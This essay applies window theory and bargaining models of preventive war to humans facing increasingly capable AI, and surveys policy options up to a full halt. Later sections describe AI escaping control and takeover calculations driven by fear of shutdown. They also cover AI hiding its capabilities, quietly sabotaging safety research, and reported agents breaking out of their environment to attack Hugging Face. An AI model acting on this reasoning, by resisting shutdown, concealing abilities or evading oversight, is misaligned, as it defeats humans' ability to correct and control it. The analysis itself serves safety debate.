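# Windows of opportunity and when humans should act against a rising AI capability

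## Why a declining side is tempted to act now

Window theory is a group of hypotheses in international relations about how changes in relative power make war more likely. A government that watches a rival grow stronger may conclude that it could fight now on tolerable terms or in ten years on bad ones. If it expects a conflict eventually, fighting now looks better. Scholars developed the theory for wars between states, but the reasoning requires only two parties with opposed interests and a shifting balance of power, so it can extend to other pairs, including humans and increasingly capable AI systems.

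The idea that a declining side is tempted to act now is at least as old as Thucydides, who traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and Sparta's fear of it. The MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera turned it into a testable hypothesis in *Causes of War* (1999). The fourth chapter examines one of the book's five hypotheses about power and war, that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply.

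The declining side is the party that can expect to lose power relative to the other, called the rising side. Power here means a party's chance of winning if the two come into conflict, and a power shift is a change in that chance over time. A country can therefore decline while its army and economy grow every year, if its rival's grow faster.

A window of opportunity is a period in which a side can achieve something that it will be unable to achieve later. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a side faces, or is starting to face, harm that it could not defend itself against. A single power shift often opens both for the declining side. In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy gives the example of German military leaders in 1914. They were confident that Germany could defeat Russia in a one-on-one war for years to come, but feared that by 1917 it might be unable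 to win a two-front war against Russia and France. They saw a window of opportunity that would close around 1917, when a window of vulnerability would open.

Preventive action means acting now to forestall a shift in power against one's own side. People often confuse it with preemptive action, which forestalls an attack that a side thinks is imminent. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is a standard example of preemption. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because it targeted a capability Iraq did not yet have.

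Some scholars distinguish preemption from prevention only by timing, with preemption answering a near threat and prevention a distant one. Van Evera distinguishes them by motive, because the motive affects which side wants war and what might avert it. A first-strike advantage gives both sides a reason to attack, whereas a power shift gives one only to the declining side, which wants war at once while the rising side wants to avoid it. Better warning of attack can calm two rivals who each fear a surprise attack, but it does not reassure a government worried about the balance of power in ten years. Levy adds that preemptors would rather have no war at all, while preventers want one soon. Preventers may still prefer that the other side appear to start it, as German leaders did in 1914 when they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

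Levy uses the term "preventive war" only for military force. Preventive action in the wider sense also includes arms programmes, new alliances, covert action and economic renewal, which can serve the same aim.

### From a power shift to a war

The simplest way for a power shift to lead to war is a deliberate attack by the declining side. A government that thinks war is likely later, and expects to do worse in it then, will prefer to fight now. This preference depends largely on the belief that war is likely, because an attacker gives up peace, and the sooner it expects that peace to end anyway, the less it thinks it is losing.

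The same calculation also makes a declining side careless of risk. Even if it would not set out to start a war, it may bully harder in a crisis, because a war now would not be as bad as one later. Van Evera gives the United States in the 1950s as an example in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, his notes for a course he taught at MIT in 2018.

A declining side rushes to settle its disputes while it still has the strength to get good terms, and this haste can do damage even where nobody wants a war. Negotiators run out of time before they reach an agreement that slower talks might have found. Van Evera gives this explanation for the breakdowns between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939 and between Britain and France in 1755. Rushed diplomacy also leaves no time for warnings, so each government underestimates how far the other is prepared to go, as Finland did with the Soviet Union in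 1939.

Diplomacy is also harder because the rising side will be better able to break its promises as it grows stronger, which makes them less valuable now. A declining side that sees this may give up on agreements altogether, leaving disputes to worsen that the two could have settled. This problem is the most fundamental part of the theory, and later writers formalized it.

The rising side may also add to the danger. In his notes, Van Evera cites Robert Gilpin, another theorist of power shifts, for the view that rising states come to believe their new strength entitles them to more status and a wider sphere of influence, and that they come into conflict with other states when they demand them.

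Still, a rising side that thinks clearly has good reason to wait, because each year of peace improves its position. Levy calls this strategy "buying time" and notes that historians have studied it far less than the declining side's strategy of striking early. He finds this gap awkward in the best-known case, Germany in 1914. If Germany had such a strong motive to fight early, it is not obvious why Russia confronted Germany instead of placating it until the Russian army was ready.

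A side that is waiting may also try to lull its opponent. Van Evera describes this mainly among states that hope to strike by surprise, which hide their strength and keep quiet about their grievances so that the victim will not prepare. In November 1950, five days before its great offensive in Korea, China released twenty-seven wounded American prisoners with a friendly wave, partly to suggest that its forces were short of supplies and retreating. A rising side has a similar incentive over a much longer period, because a declining side that feels safe will let the window close. The rising side's good behaviour during the shift is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards, since it would be wise to look peaceful whatever its plans.

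Van Evera names two sources of windows. One is growth at home, when a state builds up its forces or economy faster than its adversary does. The other is a change of alignment, when allies join or leave and shift the balance without any buildup.

How much a shift in power matters depends on how easy conquest is. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, gives the example of two states whose ratio of forces reverses from 2:1 to 1:2. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, the reversal matters little, since neither state could conquer the other before or after. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's forces, the state that could have conquered its rival can now be conquered by it. Van Evera uses the example to explain surprise attacks, but it applies equally to slow shifts. A declining side has less need to strike when defence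 is strong, because it can hold out even after it has declined, and its strike would probably fail anyway. When attack is strong, small changes in force cause great alarm. Arms races open windows as one side or the other pulls ahead, and secrecy widens them by delaying a state's reaction to its rival's build-up.

### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

The argument so far does not explain why the two sides fail to reach a deal. War is destructive, so if two governments can both foresee roughly how a war would go, they could divide whatever is at stake along the same lines and share what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treated the failure to reach such a deal as the central puzzle about war, and he complained that the usual talk of preventive war does not address it. The rising side does not want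 to be attacked while it is weak, so an explanation of preventive war has to show why that side does not offer enough, now and later, to make the declining side content with peace.

Fearon argues that a declining side is tempted to act now because the rising side cannot bind itself. Both sides would prefer a bargain to conflict, but the bargain fails because the rising side cannot be trusted to keep it once it is stronger. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon credits Van Evera's 1984 doctoral dissertation with the most developed earlier treatment of the point.

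A small example, simpler than Fearon's own model, shows how the bargain fails. Two sides divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The winner of a war this year takes both prizes, while the winner of a war next year takes only the second. Fighting in either year subtracts 0.1 from each side's total. The rising side proposes each division, and the declining side either accepts or goes to war. This year the declining side would win a war with probability 0.7, so war now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it.

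Now suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.3 next year. A war over the second prize would then be worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it, so the rising side will offer only 0.2. The rising side can try to compensate in advance, but the most it can hand over this year is the whole first prize, worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to the declining side, which fights because war now is worth 1.3.

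If the declining side's chance falls only to 0.5, next year's offer rises to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and peace can be worth up to 1.4 to it. The rising side can then keep the peace by giving the declining side 0.9 of the first prize and 0.4 of the second, which equals the 1.3 it would get from war.

The war in the harsher case leaves both sides worse off than a deal could. Suppose the rising side gave up all of the first prize and 0.4 of the second. The declining side would get 1.4 instead of the 1.3 it can expect from fighting now, and the rising side would get 0.6 instead of 0.5 (0.3 × 2 − 0.1). But next year the rising side will need to give only 0.2. Both sides know this today, and no third party can hold the rising side to 0.4.

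Raising the cost of war does not help, at least within limits. If the cost doubles to 0.2, war now is worth only 1.2 to the declining side. But its threat to fight next year weakens by the same amount, so the best peace it can get falls to 1.1, which is still worse than war now.

The result depends heavily on who makes the offers. If the declining side could set the terms next year, it would leave the rising side only what war would bring it, 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and keep 0.4 for itself. Peace would then be worth up to 1.4 to the declining side even if its chance of winning fell to 0.3, so there would be no war. It would prefer to fight only if that chance fell below 0.2.

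In Fearon's full model the bargaining goes on for ever. Write p₁ for the rising side's chance of winning now, p₂ for its higher chance from the next period onwards, c for the declining side's cost of war, and δ for the weight, between 0 and 1, that both sides give to the next period relative to the present one. The declining side attacks whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

For sides that care about the future nearly as much as the present, the right-hand side is close to zero, so a modest shift is enough. If δ is 0.9 and war does the declining side damage equal to a full period's prize, a rise in its rival's chances from 0.30 to 0.35 is enough to tempt it to act now.

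That seems too easy, partly because of how the model treats the cost of war. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in a closely related model by Fearon, war has a one-off cost, which is almost nothing compared with an endless stream of prizes when the sides are patient. In Powell's own version, war permanently destroys a fixed fraction of everything at stake, the declining side makes the offers, and the cost does restrain the parties. If war destroys a tenth of the total, very patient sides fight when the chance of winning shifts by more than about 11 percentage points. If it destroys three tenths, the shift must exceed about 43 points.

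Powell also derived a general condition under which bargaining fails whoever makes the offers. The bargaining surplus is what remains of the total after each side has taken the amount it could secure by fighting now. Bargaining fails if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next. In the two-year example, the surplus is 0.2, the combined cost of the war. When the declining side's chances fall from 0.7 to 0.3, the rising side's value for fighting increases by only 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6, so the war in that case depended on who made the offers. If the declining side's chances fell to 0.1 instead, the rising side's value would increase by 0.3, to 0.8, and war would follow whoever made the offers.

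In Fearon's model, a declining side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia, but it would have gained great leverage as a dominant seller of oil.

The declining side can be tempted to act now even if the rising side is neither malicious nor hard to read. In the model, each side understands the other's motives perfectly, and both would like to avoid the costs of war. The declining side still distrusts the rising side, because the rising side will find it profitable to demand more once it is stronger. Reassurance about intentions therefore doesn't solve the problem. In Fearon's view, this is why a Russian promise in 1914 to show restraint in the Balkans would have been worthless, even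 if it was sincere.

Fearon observes, however, that the rising side may gain by limiting or transferring away the sources of its new power, because doing so removes the motive to attack it. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. If the declining side could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not fall and it would have no reason to fight this year, but that promise is as hard to believe as the rising side's.

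The pace of the shift also matters. Powell discusses another of Fearon's models, in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. The weaker state gives ground step by step and never fights, even though each concession leads to further demands, so long as each small loss of land causes only a small loss of strength. Fighting breaks out when the balance of strength jumps at some point, such as a mountain pass or a river. Under Powell's more demanding assumptions about the cost of war, the jump has to be fairly large.

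Powell found the same mechanism behind preemption. A state that chooses to talk when it could have struck first gives that advantage to its opponent, which is a sudden shift in power. He also describes a motive for war that involves no such shift. A state may tire of paying every year for the forces that deter an attack and decide that one attempt to remove the threat would be cheaper.

### What strengthens or weakens the motive

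Most declining sides do not attack. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from acquiring nuclear weapons. Levy set out the conditions under which the preventive motive is strong, drawing on a literature he describes as more a set of separate hypotheses than a finished theory.

The temptation to act depends first on the size of the expected shift. The larger the rival's future advantage, the worse the declining side would do in a later war and the more it would have to concede to avoid one. A shift that puts the rival ahead is more dangerous than one that only narrows the gap. Smaller shifts can still provoke force if they carry the rival across a military threshold. The clearest threshold is possessing nuclear weapons, but a new railway can also be one. Japan decided to fight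 Russia in 1904 partly because the trans-Siberian line was nearing completion, which would have let Russia move far more forces to the Far East.

The permanence of a decline matters because a side that expects to recover can wait. British leaders in the mid-1930s thought that Germany's gains would be temporary, and Levy regards this belief as the critical factor behind appeasement. Speed matters because leaders rarely know how far a rival will rise, so they take the pace of its growth as a clue to where it will end up. A fast shift also leaves less time to rearm, find allies or come to terms, which makes force look like the only remaining choice.

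A declining side also has a stronger motive to act now if it expects its rival to use its new strength to fight or extort, because of an old rivalry or an unsettled territorial claim. The motive is weaker if the declining side has other ways to protect itself. Both factors influenced Israel's reaction to Egypt's purchase of Czech arms in 1955, since Israeli leaders believed that another war was inevitable and had failed to obtain arms from France or the United States.

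Acting now, like waiting, carries risks and losses, and the motive to act weakens as they grow. Prevention is more attractive when victory looks likely and the expected losses are small, which is why weak states seldom try it against strong ones; Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the notable exception. For a limited strike against a single capability, Levy would want to know whether the strike would destroy enough to matter, how the target would respond and how soon it could rebuild. If the target could rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to be worth the risk. Third parties can give a state reasons to act or reasons to wait. So can the wider order among states, which a preventive war may damage even when it succeeds.

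Domestic politics can give an elected leader a reason to wait, because the leader personally bears the consequences of fighting now, while a successor bears those of delay. Psychology may favour acting, since a declining side by definition faces losses, and Levy cites evidence that people take greater risks when they face losses than when they stand to gain. He leaves open which tendency is usually stronger.

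He also cautions against overstating the motive, because he can think of no war in which it was enough on its own. Fearon says much the same of 1914. Fear of Russian growth made Berlin far more willing to risk war, but it led to war only in combination with other causes.

### Real windows and imagined ones

Nearly every item on Levy's list is a forecast. A declining side has to estimate how strong its rival will become, how soon, for how long and with what intentions, and what it could achieve by acting now. In a false window, decision-makers believe in an opportunity that does not exist or is much smaller than they think.

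Van Evera argues that false windows cause most of the harm. He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably arose from real or imagined windows. He thinks real windows are few and seldom large, but that states often exaggerate them and then adopt policies that lead to war. In his course notes, he calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality" and quotes Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who said that preventive war usually amounted to committing "suicide from fear of death".

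The two-year example makes that remark precise. The declining side fought because it believed that its chance of winning was 0.7 now and would be 0.3 later. Its reasoning was sound, but war could still have been a mistake if either estimate was wrong. Suppose its true chance now was only 0.5, and it was right about the future. War now was then worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9, and it turned down a peace worth as much as 1.2. Suppose instead that it was right about the present, but its chance would have fallen only to 0.5. A deal could then have held, and the war was unnecessary.

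Not everyone thinks preventive motives are rare. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every great-power war from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's claim is compatible with Van Evera's, since Taylor was describing why governments fought and Van Evera is judging whether they had reason to. Van Evera's position depends on judgements about what would have happened if the declining side had waited, which nobody can observe directly. He tests the theory on Japan in 1940–1941, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States in 1950–1954.

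In his course notes, Van Evera asks why governments see windows that do not exist, but he does not answer the question. His 1998 article gives part of an explanation. Governments tend to overrate how easy conquest is, and a government that does so will also overrate what a given change in forces would let its rival do. Arms races also change military strength so quickly that estimates of relative power become confused. Van Evera says the roots of the belief in easy conquest are obscure, so remedies are hard to find.

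## How far humans and AI fit the theory

Window theory fits humans and AI only if AI systems gain power relative to humans. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that they will. He applies Fearon's bargaining model with AI systems as the rising state, so humans face the commitment problem and have a motive to fight early. AI systems capable of strategy would foresee that motive and might strike first.

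### AI progress as a power shift

Goldstein expects the shift partly because of scaling laws, under which each tenfold increase in training data or computing power improves a language model's accuracy by a predictable amount. Developers have a financial reason to keep adding both.

Progress can also come in jumps. Goldstein cites experiments in which language models failed at a task until they were trained with enough computing power, and then could suddenly do it. His remaining reason is recursive self-improvement. Developers already use AI to improve AI, and if each improvement speeds up the next, capability could grow exponentially. Following Fearon and Levy, he thinks jumps and self-improvement are the most dangerous because they make the shift in power abrupt or fast.

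This argument is weakest in its step from capability to power. Goldstein himself notes that there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of victory. If a model suddenly learned arithmetic, its test score would jump, but it would be no harder to defeat. The jumps that matter would take AI systems past a threshold comparable to a state's first nuclear weapon, such as being able to keep data centres running without human workers.

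Goldstein adds that some bargains humans might want would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would make an AI weaker, and gaining the right to improve itself would make it stronger. Compromising doesn't help much, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift power somewhat.

The argument covers only AI systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems pose little risk, so humans have no need to bargain with them. Much stronger systems would lose so little by fighting that they would have no need to bargain with humans. Goldstein calls the range between these extremes a wide middle.

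A commenter on Goldstein's online summary of the paper doubted that the window is wide. If AI systems passed through it in a few months, the commitment problem would matter only briefly. That would strengthen the case for acting early, because humans who waited would soon reach a point where no deal could protect them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the only chance to stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would come before it reached that level.

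### How AI differs from a rival state

Humans can decide, at least in part, how fast AI improves, because they design the systems, pay for them and supply their electricity, whereas Germany in 1914 could not decide how fast Russia built its railways. This weakens the case for stopping AI development at once, since humans could choose a gradual shift in power, which is less dangerous than a sudden one.

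That control lasts only while AI systems need what humans supply. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how far this need protects people. An AI that does not care about humans will leave them better off than they were before AI only if

x < 1 − θ + γ.

In the theory, x is the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before, θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without humans, and γ is the fraction that humans could make it lose if the two sides failed to agree. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that humans need only a fifth of them. If humans cannot make the AI lose any output, its need for them stops protecting them once it could produce 80% of its output alone. If they could make it lose a tenth of its output, that threshold rises to 90%.

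The window closes when AI systems become independent of humans, which need not be when they overtake humans at most tasks. This condition does not include capability directly, but Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that more capable systems will also be more independent. If that is right, humans have a reason to act while AI still depends on them, even if it seems harmless at the time.

A declining state usually gains little from its rival's growth, but AI companies, their investors and their customers all gain from better AI. Stopping would mean giving up those gains, which weakens the case for acting before the danger is clear. The rising party may also be a group of humans. Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool, whoever controls it gains the power, and everyone else depends on how much that group cares about them.

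The theory usually treats the declining side as a single decision-maker, but humans are divided into many states and companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among American AI developers that progress may soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs have asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

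Each lab therefore faces two power shifts. Humans may be declining relative to AI, but a lab that stops will decline relative to its competitors. States face the same problem. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would readily attack the other's AI programme, since both have nuclear weapons, but they think either might risk war if the other seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

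Humans can lose their leverage if they are divided, even while AI still needs them. In Mohseni's model, if an AI can buy an essential input from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Only a supplier that the AI cannot replace, such as a coalition controlling all the advanced chips, keeps its bargaining power. A halt by one company or country is therefore worth less than a joint one. But a joint halt takes time to negotiate, which is a reason to prepare it early.

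Humans may be able to stop AI with only an order, without the force often needed to stop a rival state's growth. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). A company can also choose to pause its own work. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

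In Mohseni's two-period model, humans can freeze the existing arrangement without first winning a war, which makes early action more attractive than it is in the models of war. They do so whenever the later bargain would leave them worse off. A halt can still be wasteful, because more capable AI might have produced enough for both sides to gain if it could have committed to sharing.

In the model, a halt works and preserves the present terms. In reality, a halt leaves the knowledge of how to build AI intact, so Levy's question about how soon the target of a strike could rebuild applies here too. Ordering a halt is also enough only while AI systems cannot resist. Rendall and colleagues expect that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet, or persuade people to leave it switched on. Humans might then have to fight for a halt that they can now simply order, which strengthens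 the case for acting while an order is still enough.

### Whether AI is a party at all

A bargaining model applies only if the other side has lasting interests, which AI systems may lack. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models' mistakes look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They gave several models released in 2025 the same questions and coding tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each. They split the errors into a consistent part, where a model kept going wrong in the same way, and a random part.

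The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent and sometimes less so. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

However, a model may give inconsistent answers and still have consistent goals, just as a person may guess differently each time at a hard question and still want the same things. Combining several attempts also made the models' errors less random, and a developer can run many copies of a model at once.

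It is also uncertain whether AI systems would act together. Another commenter on Goldstein's summary objected that neither humans nor AIs are likely to form a unified party. Goldstein replied that his argument requires only one AI, or a group acting collectively, that is powerful enough to compete with human states. In the full paper he suggests that AI systems could start with small joint actions such as strikes, and that even poorly coordinated ones might wage something like a guerrilla war. There is already some evidence of coordination. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents organised the Hugging Face attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. A few days of cooperation does not show that AI systems would share interests for years.

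If AI systems have no stable interests, there is no commitment problem, because they cannot make promises to keep or break. One commenter compared AI disaster to a hurricane, with which nobody can negotiate. People still have reason to build sea walls before a hurricane arrives, so a window of vulnerability can exist without an opponent. But random failures should also appear in weak systems, whereas a patient adversary would behave well until it was strong. If the danger is random failure, humans could therefore expect more warning, which weakens the case for acting soon.

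### The AI's own closing window

A rising state can usually wait, but an individual AI model may not be able to. AI as a whole can grow stronger while each model has only a short time to pursue its goals, because its developer may retrain it in a way that changes them or replace it with a successor that has different ones.

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers when a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would try to seize power. The model would have to weigh how fast its goals are likely to change against how fast its chance of success improves. The first attempt might therefore come from a fairly weak model that humans could defeat. Commenters replied that such a model might do better by trading with humans or arguing openly for its values, and that AI systems are unlikely to have fixed goals worth defending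 this way.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when an AI would gain from a takeover. Suppose an AI earns one unit of reward at each step, values each later step at 99% of the one before, and faces a 1% chance at every step that humans will permanently shut it down. Cooperating is then worth about 50 units to it. Seizing control removes the risk of shutdown and is worth 99 units minus any loss from the takeover itself, so the AI gains if that loss is less than about 49 units.

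Saklakov's result depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, and a takeover had no other downside, the same AI would need about a 51% chance of success to make it worth trying. With a 10% chance, it would gain by trying only if the risk of shutdown were above about 9% per step.

A threat of shutdown can therefore push a weak AI towards a gamble it would otherwise refuse. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects humans to try to shut it down. Both may then want to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. This is a reason to be cautious about announcing a halt long in advance, but the effect depends heavily on what humans plan to stop. A plan to switch off existing models worsens those models' position, while a halt to training new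 ones may improve it by preventing their successors.

An AI in this position might instead hide its abilities. In Mohseni's model, if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI gains by appearing weaker, whether or not it shares their goals, provided that hiding has few drawbacks and is likely enough to work.

A misaligned AI might also make a deal with humans. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned models with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a model has little reason to trust that its successors will share its goals. Its developers failed to give it the goals they wanted, and it would have to do better than they did at shaping the next model's goals, in secret. It might therefore accept payment for revealing that it is misaligned, or for no longer sabotaging safety research.

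The time for such deals may be short. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that if progress is very fast, models may go almost directly from being so weak that humans don't need a deal to being so strong that no offer humans would be willing to make could satisfy them. The humans negotiating may also lack the authority to promise what the AI wants.

Whether the AI's closing window gives humans more time depends on what an AI would do if a takeover were unlikely to succeed. The discussion of the LessWrong post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* raises the possibility that an AI with a 10% chance of success might try anyway, because it expects stronger AIs to come later. A failed attempt would warn humans, and if they could count on one, they could wait for it. But Redwood Research imagines a model that never attempts a takeover and instead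 quietly sabotages safety work. Nobody discovers that it is misaligned, and a more capable successor takes control. The possibility of an early, clumsy attempt is therefore a weak reason for humans to delay acting.

### What humans can do

Humans who believe their window is closing have many options short of a complete halt. Because they may be wrong about the window, it matters how easily they could undo each measure.

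Reporting rules are the easiest to reverse. They require developers to disclose things like large training runs, test results and accidents, but don't stop any work. A review before release goes slightly further. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a review that gives the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The review is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). An unnecessary review would delay a release by about a month.

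Deployment limits restrict who may use a model, or for what. By October 2026 the United States had what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models, under a framework the government had not published. The developer still has the model while its use is restricted, so it can restore access soon after the government lifts the limit, although some customers may have gone elsewhere. For the same reason, these limits do little about a model that is dangerous inside the company that built it.

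Caps on computing power target the power shift itself by limiting how much a developer may use to train a model. A government could lift a cap in a day, but developers would not recover the lost training time, and chipmakers might have cancelled new factories. A pause in training has similar drawbacks, though a stated end date lets companies keep their staff and plan to resume. An open-ended halt is harder to undo because research teams break up and investors move their money elsewhere.

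Shutdown means switching off systems that people already use. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported on a bipartisan bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. In November 2026, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reviewed three Californian and federal proposals for emergency powers, none of which was law yet. A developer that keeps a copy of the model can restart it, but businesses and public services that rely on it would have to manage without it until then.

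Destroying the models, the chips or the data centres is the hardest step to reverse, since rebuilding them could take years. It is also the closest to preventive war in the ordinary sense, especially if one country does it to another.

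## The case for halting early

The best-known argument for an immediate, open-ended halt comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*). They want governments to prevent anyone from building one for decades. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the book's website, they write that this amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely, because nobody knows how far AI can safely go.

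MIRI's governance team has drafted an international agreement to carry this out, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues share the book's pessimism, but they think a halt would be justified even at the roughly 10% chance of AI causing human extinction that many experts estimate. They point out that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely.

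In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a shorter statement with a similar demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* makes lifting the prohibition conditional on broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and on strong public support. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement, against 5% for carrying on as now. People could sign without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone or endorsing MIRI's plan.

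### The four premises

The argument for stopping early has four premises:

1. AI systems become harder to control as they become more capable.
2. The first serious failure of control may be irreversible.
3. A clear warning may never come before that failure.
4. Limits are cheapest while training needs large and visible computing sites.

The first premise starts from how developers make AI. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to predict what the model will do in a new situation, or set them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Current models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, and users can still trick them into giving answers that developers have tried to block. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers who have not solved these problems will solve the harder ones that appear in more capable systems.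 If control falls further behind with each generation, it is better to stop at an earlier one. This argument may not hold, though, because some failures may come from a lack of capability and disappear as models improve.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second premise with Apollo 1. After a fire killed its three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another essay on the book's website, they argue that AI developers could not recover in this way, because a superintelligence that had taken control would not allow a second attempt. Developers also cannot trace today's smaller failures to a cause, so they retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Going slightly too far would then be much worse than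 stopping too soon, which favours a wide safety margin and an earlier halt.

If the third premise is true, a government that waits for a clear warning may act too late. It has to decide when to halt without such a warning, and only an early halt is likely to come before the danger.

The fourth premise is about what humans can still do. The largest data centres of 2025 held hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and training a leading model took months. Each chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so such a site needs as much as a small city, and satellites can find it. Hiding one inside a mountain would not help much. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that running 200,000 chips on diesel generators would take about twenty tanker trucks of fuel a day. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes a machine essential for the most advanced chips, and a rival supply chain would probably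 take more than a decade to build.

These advantages shrink as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years and about 15 in eight, given the same chips and training time. If governments wait until a dangerous model exists, they must also control the computers that could run a copy, not just the sites that could train another, and running a model takes much less hardware than training one.

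The argument needs the second premise, that humans could not recover from the first serious failure. If they could recover, they could continue developing AI, learn from the failure and stop then. The other premises can be weaker. The first can be just that control might fail to keep up, since even a modest chance of an irreversible disaster is a strong reason to stop. The third and fourth can partly substitute for each other. Governments would need to act early if limits would stop working before a clear warning came, even if that warning were certain. They would also need to act early if they could not tell when waiting any longer would be too late, even if limits would work just as well later.

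Critics therefore ask whether the irreversible failure would ever happen. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that an AI that can kill its makers differs from one that cannot, but doubts that this difference would make safety methods developed on weaker systems fail. He notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Nobody can cleanly test in advance whether the methods would still work. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares the problem to the one King Lear faced when he had to guess how his daughters would treat him once they held power over him.

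A Lawfare review calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the goals its developers intend (alignment), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. These correspond roughly to the first three premises. They count heavily against the book's near-certainty, but much less against the version of the argument that needs only a 10% risk, because that version already assumes the uncertainty.

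### Why no event may serve as an alarm

The third premise has a longer history. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) responded to people who thought it was too early to work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans at all kinds of tasks. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

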